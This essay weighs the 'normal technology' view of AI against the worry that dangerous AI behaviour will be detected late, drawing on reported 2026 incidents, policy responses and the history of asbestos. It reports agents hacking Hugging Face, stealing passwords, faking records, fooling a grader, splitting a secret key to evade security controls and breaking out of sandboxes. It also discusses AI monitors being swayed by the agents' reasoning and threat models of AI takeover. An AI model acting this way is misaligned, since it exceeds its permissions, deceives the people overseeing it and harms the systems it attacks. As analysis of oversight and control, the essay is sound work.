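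Transparency rules may achieve less than their supporters hope. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that openly tried to persuade people got 61.2% of them to choose a sponsored book. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the books, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could have been chance. The participants chose between books that cost them nothing, so the result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. But AI could still sway a choice between equally good options without persuading anyone to do that. A duty to give auditors the underlying records would probably help more than labelling.

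Competition could worsen the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies hand decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to those that do. Breaking up a dominant AI company would do little to reduce that pressure and might increase it. Having a choice of developers also wouldn't help much with a fault they all share, such as the bias towards AI in all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested.

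The reply is also weaker where the remedies depend on the same AI systems. A government that relies on AI to draft its competition rules and analyse its procurement data may struggle to notice gradual shifts in the rules or the analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, partly because people remain in control in the world they describe. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose that control, so assuming it continues doesn't answer them.

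A better objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. On this view, a public that distrusted AI could force a change of course long before any auditor had measured a tilt.

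That seems plausible, so a response doesn't always have to wait for detection. But people who oppose something before they understand it can easily choose the wrong target. Christiano expected populist demands for reform and thought most would be badly directed. He also expected countries that did slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes attachment as well as resistance. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, for example, people mobilised to get it back.

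## Which warning signs each side predicts, and whether they are acted on

The public can demand changes before anyone has measured the harm, but people first have to decide whether news about AI is good or bad. When a company catches an agent stealing a password, one reader may conclude that oversight is working, while another may see the kind of small, clumsy failure that Christiano expected to come before the large ones. Because the incident fits both views, it can't help anyone choose between them.

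### What each view predicts

Neither Christiano nor Narayanan and Kapoor set out their predictions as a list, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Sign | Normal-technology view | Late-detection worry | Do both predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy attempts come first | Yes, and people learn from them | Yes, while systems are still unskilled | Yes |
| The public reacts strongly to visible failures | Yes, and companies have to change | Yes, but the remedies that would work seem too expensive | Yes |
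| AI does more of the oversight | Yes, and defenders get better tools | Yes, and the tools share the faults of what they check | Yes |
| Visible failures become rarer | Yes, once developers fix the causes | Yes, once systems hide better | Yes |
| Test awareness rises | Perhaps, but tests still predict behaviour in use | Yes, and tests stop predicting behaviour in use | Partly |
| Dependence on AI grows | Slowly, and people can still manage without it | Quickly, and the alternatives disappear | Partly |
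| People expose misbehaviour before it does serious harm | Yes, even as agents become more capable | Only until agents are skilled enough | No |
| New audits turn up old, missed cases | Fewer and milder ones each year | More serious ones, after longer delays | No |
| Safeguards improve after a failure | Yes, and they prevent related failures too | They prevent only the behaviour people saw | No |

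In the summer of 2026, AI systems made clumsy attempts to gain influence, the public reacted strongly, and people made more use of AI to check AI. Both views predict all three developments, so even alarming ones can't settle the dispute.

Even when both sides predict a warning sign, its details may be informative. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing in September that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI to monitor AI. The two views differ on how well AI will do this monitoring. Hjalmar Wijk, who used AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the misbehaving agents' reasoning often swayed them. "It was very credulous," he said of the analysis, according to The Indian Express's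 *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Credulity is less worrying than dishonesty because better instructions or a different model might correct it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Wijk's co-investigator Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect the AI analysts of sabotage, but didn't expect that to remain true of future systems. Investigators could measure credulity by planting false explanations in a set of records and counting how often their AI analysts accept them.

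At the same hearing, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, predicted that people at AI companies would become like the board of a firm staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. A company could also measure how close it is to this level of dependence by asking its engineers to explain a month of changes to their own systems without AI help.

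The last three rows of the table are the most useful, but the first of them may give an answer too late, because both views predict the same record of early exposure until the first serious harm that nobody caught in time. The other two can be checked sooner. Auditors can re-examine old models and records with newer methods, as EleutherAI proposed. Developers can test whether a repair was broad or narrow. For example, if they train the payroll agent not to create spare administrator accounts, they can check whether it has also stopped saving passwords it doesn't need.

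### How each side reads the incidents of 2026

In a September essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the agents' early exposure and poor concealment support their "continuity hypothesis." They also point to the fierce public reaction and credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure.

They concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how unevenly AI would progress and therefore how quickly it could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

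The point about precautions is the most damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the normal-technology view relies on people checking systems more strictly as the stakes rise, and OpenAI was testing some of its models most capable of hacking without safeguards that already existed. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by putting more weight on AI control, which means measures outside the model, such as isolating it and monitoring what it does. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They want developers to be liable for what their agents do.

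*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, offers a more relaxed reading. The phrase "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems are so complex that even flawless management can't prevent every failure. Perrow thought this might be a reason to redesign or abandon such technologies, but the Foundation concludes that society can decide to live with the accidents and learn from them.

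Its main example is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence overnight. Five weeks later, officials announced a permanent emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. Getting strangers in different countries to trust one another with information about attacks was harder and took until about 2005.

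This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from an accident that does little harm, but it is less encouraging about how quickly they learn. The Foundation itself warns that nobody has almost two decades this time. Its use of the label "normal accident" is also questionable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that known precautions would have stopped OpenAI's agents, the attack was an ordinary failure to take precautions rather than a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Such a failure is easier to fix but reflects worse on the company.

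Researchers closer to the evidence were more alarmed. In May, METR had said it expected unauthorised deployments to become much harder to stop within months. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, later wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her post at length.

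Cotra's figure is an impression of distance, not a probability, and nobody can check it. But she also made a checkable prediction that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden and lasting deployment inside an AI company. A fair test would have to measure what agents could do if they tried, because they might be capable of this without doing it.

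Cotra told Patel in the interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She thought the agents could easily have put as much effort into fooling people as they put into fooling the automated grader.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the agents' failure to hide well from humans as a sign that agents are exposed early. If Cotra is right, the agents hid poorly mostly because of whom they were trying to deceive, and that could change quickly. METR's findings that agents were weak at stealth in early 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In a later, less comforting case, an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, splitting it into pieces to get past security controls, according to ITWeb. Evaluators could investigate further by instructing agents to hide from human investigators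 and recording how long they stay hidden.

By November, Christiano had become much more worried about the near future. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him telling Patel that risk assessment and governance were "probably not mature enough to notice" when things started to go wrong.

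The two sides therefore still disagree about how likely disaster is, but the year's events brought them closer on policy. Both now want outsiders to hold AI companies to account.

### How to read a quiet year

If companies report fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026, developers may have fixed the underlying problems, or agents may have become better at hiding them. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, according to Christiano's lectures, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Either explanation could also account for the fall in sandbox breakouts with Mythos 5.2.

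Some invented numbers show how little a quiet year proves. Suppose the chance of fewer reports is 70% if developers have fixed the problems and 50% if agents are hiding them. The rule for updating a belief is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if fixed / chance of the evidence if hidden)

Someone who starts at even odds multiplies 1 by 0.7/0.5 and gets odds of 1.4, so the quiet year raises their probability only from 50% to 58%.

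Suppose that outside auditors arrive unannounced, search the companies' records and find no unreported cases. If the chance of this is 90% when the problems are fixed and 30% when they are hidden, the odds that they are fixed triple to 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. The audit is more informative because its result depends much more on which explanation is true.

| Initial belief that the problems are fixed | After a quiet year | If the audit then finds nothing | If the audit then finds unreported cases |
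|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | 58% | 81% | 17% |
| 80% | 85% | 94% | 44% |

After the quiet year, a pessimist who started at 20% and an optimist who started at 80% are still 59 points apart, with the optimist now at 85%. A clean audit would then narrow the gap to 43 points. An audit that found unreported cases would lower even the optimist's estimate to 44%.

How much a clean audit shows depends on whether the auditors look where the companies haven't. If they used the same tools as the companies, they would share the companies' blind spots, and the chance of a clean result when problems are hidden might be 80% instead of 30%. A clean audit would then raise the 58% only to 61%. Unannounced audits help because companies can't prepare for them. Searching old records also helps because an agent that recognises an audit can't change how it has already behaved, although the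 agents in the Hugging Face attack did fake some of their records as they worked.

Multiplying the odds by 1.4 again after each further quiet year would overstate the evidence. If good concealment kept the first year quiet, it would probably keep the second quiet too, so the second year adds less evidence than the first.

Reports could also rise for good reasons, such as the reporting duties that begin in New York and Illinois in 2027.

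### Promises and binding changes

Narayanan and Kapoor call it an open question whether the public reaction will change how companies behave, and they treat the answer as a test of their framework. By December 2026, warnings had led to many promises, some real changes at companies and very little new law.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. It said it would isolate its test environments, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. It also paused some work on its latest Astra model after tests indicated that the model could reach a critical level of hacking ability, ITWeb reports. These steps take up computing power and delay work, so they are more than public relations. But OpenAI can reverse most of them at will. Platformer also notes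 that no rule required the company to publish so much detail about the attack.

Employees went further than their companies at first. In July, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but doesn't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking, though he thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

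In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a coordinated slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI improving itself, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Within hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Coxon told his followers that warning shots like the attack had made agreements between American companies "more viable", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

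This is roughly what Christiano hoped a warning shot would do. But an endorsement doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

The White House accord followed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super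 Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

The accord resembles one that President Biden made with many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier pledge, told Sanger (2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*) that Biden followed it with an executive order because voluntary pledges weren't enough. Trump then overrode the order. Sanger notes one improvement in the new accord: the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their organizations and give them the power to raise the alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the next two months, so this promise has at least begun to change what they do.

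| Response | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new safeguards | Isolated tests, less internet access, more monitoring | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government help in developing tools to control the pace | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No |
| California's subpoena | Evidence from OpenAI about the incidents | Yes, but it doesn't change safety practices |
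| Lawsuit against OpenAI | An order to keep its agents out of other people's systems | Only if the court agrees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models | Only if it becomes law |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. A subpoena forces a company to hand over evidence, which could reveal incidents it preferred not to publish. Europe's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has a similar purpose and could lead to fines. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group is asking for an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but no money. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

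Congress has moved more slowly. In September the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were still proposals. More than 20 state attorneys general have joined Bonta in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their products cause, like any other manufacturer. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

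There is some evidence that legal pressure leads developers to fix harmful behaviour. After a series of lawsuits over users' suicides, Transluce tested several generations of chatbots on about 690,000 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o had encouraged delusions in 82% of the relevant conversations, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Platformer credits the lawsuits with part of the improvement, which is plausible, though the study can't separate their effect from other changes in training. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern. But in these cases the harm was visible and the victims' families knew whom to sue. A company whose payroll agent has slowly made itself indispensable may not realise that anything is wrong.

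### A century from warning to ban

Asbestos shows how long a society can take to act on a warning that turns out to be right. It is one of fourteen hazards covered in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Her reports and those of her colleagues circulated among politicians, but according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, nobody refuted or acted on them. A year later, a doctor in London examined an asbestos worker who said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died at around the age of thirty. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said he had heard that conditions were improving. The inquiry didn't check the story about the nine deaths, and left asbestos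 off its list of causes of industrial disease.

Gee and Greenberg call this an early example of the common mistake of treating the absence of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm. Taking a year with few AI incidents as proof of safety would be the same mistake.

American and Canadian insurers acted sooner. By 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers, because they could act on suspicion without proof. The British government waited until a 1930 study found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. It introduced dust controls in 1931 but hardly enforced them, with only two prosecutions by 1968. Britain decided to ban the last type of asbestos in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the European Union followed in 1999. The United States announced a ban on the remaining uses of asbestos only in March 2024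 (Scientific American, *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*).

One cause of the delay has a close parallel in AI. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and factories kept improving their dust controls in the meantime. Each new set of deaths therefore reflected old conditions, and nobody could yet say how dangerous the new ones were. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they can answer almost any finding by saying that it describes older models and that nobody yet knows how dangerous the current ones are. The models in METR's report on early 2026, for example, were superseded within months of its publication.

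Money mattered as well. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on someone in particular, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely. A company that delays a model knows what it loses that quarter, but the people who might benefit from the delay don't know that they would.

The comparison has limits. The Agency's fourteen hazards were already well known when it chose them, so they can't show how often early warnings are false alarms. News of the 2026 incidents also spread much faster than Deane's reports did, and AI companies responded within weeks. But an influence-seeking AI might learn to avoid inspectors, which asbestos could not do, and for most of the century people were slow to act on what they already knew about asbestos.

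By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. A Dutch estimate quoted in the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims in the Netherlands. The Dutch government could have saved them by acting once the experts agreed, even if it had not trusted Deane's first warning.
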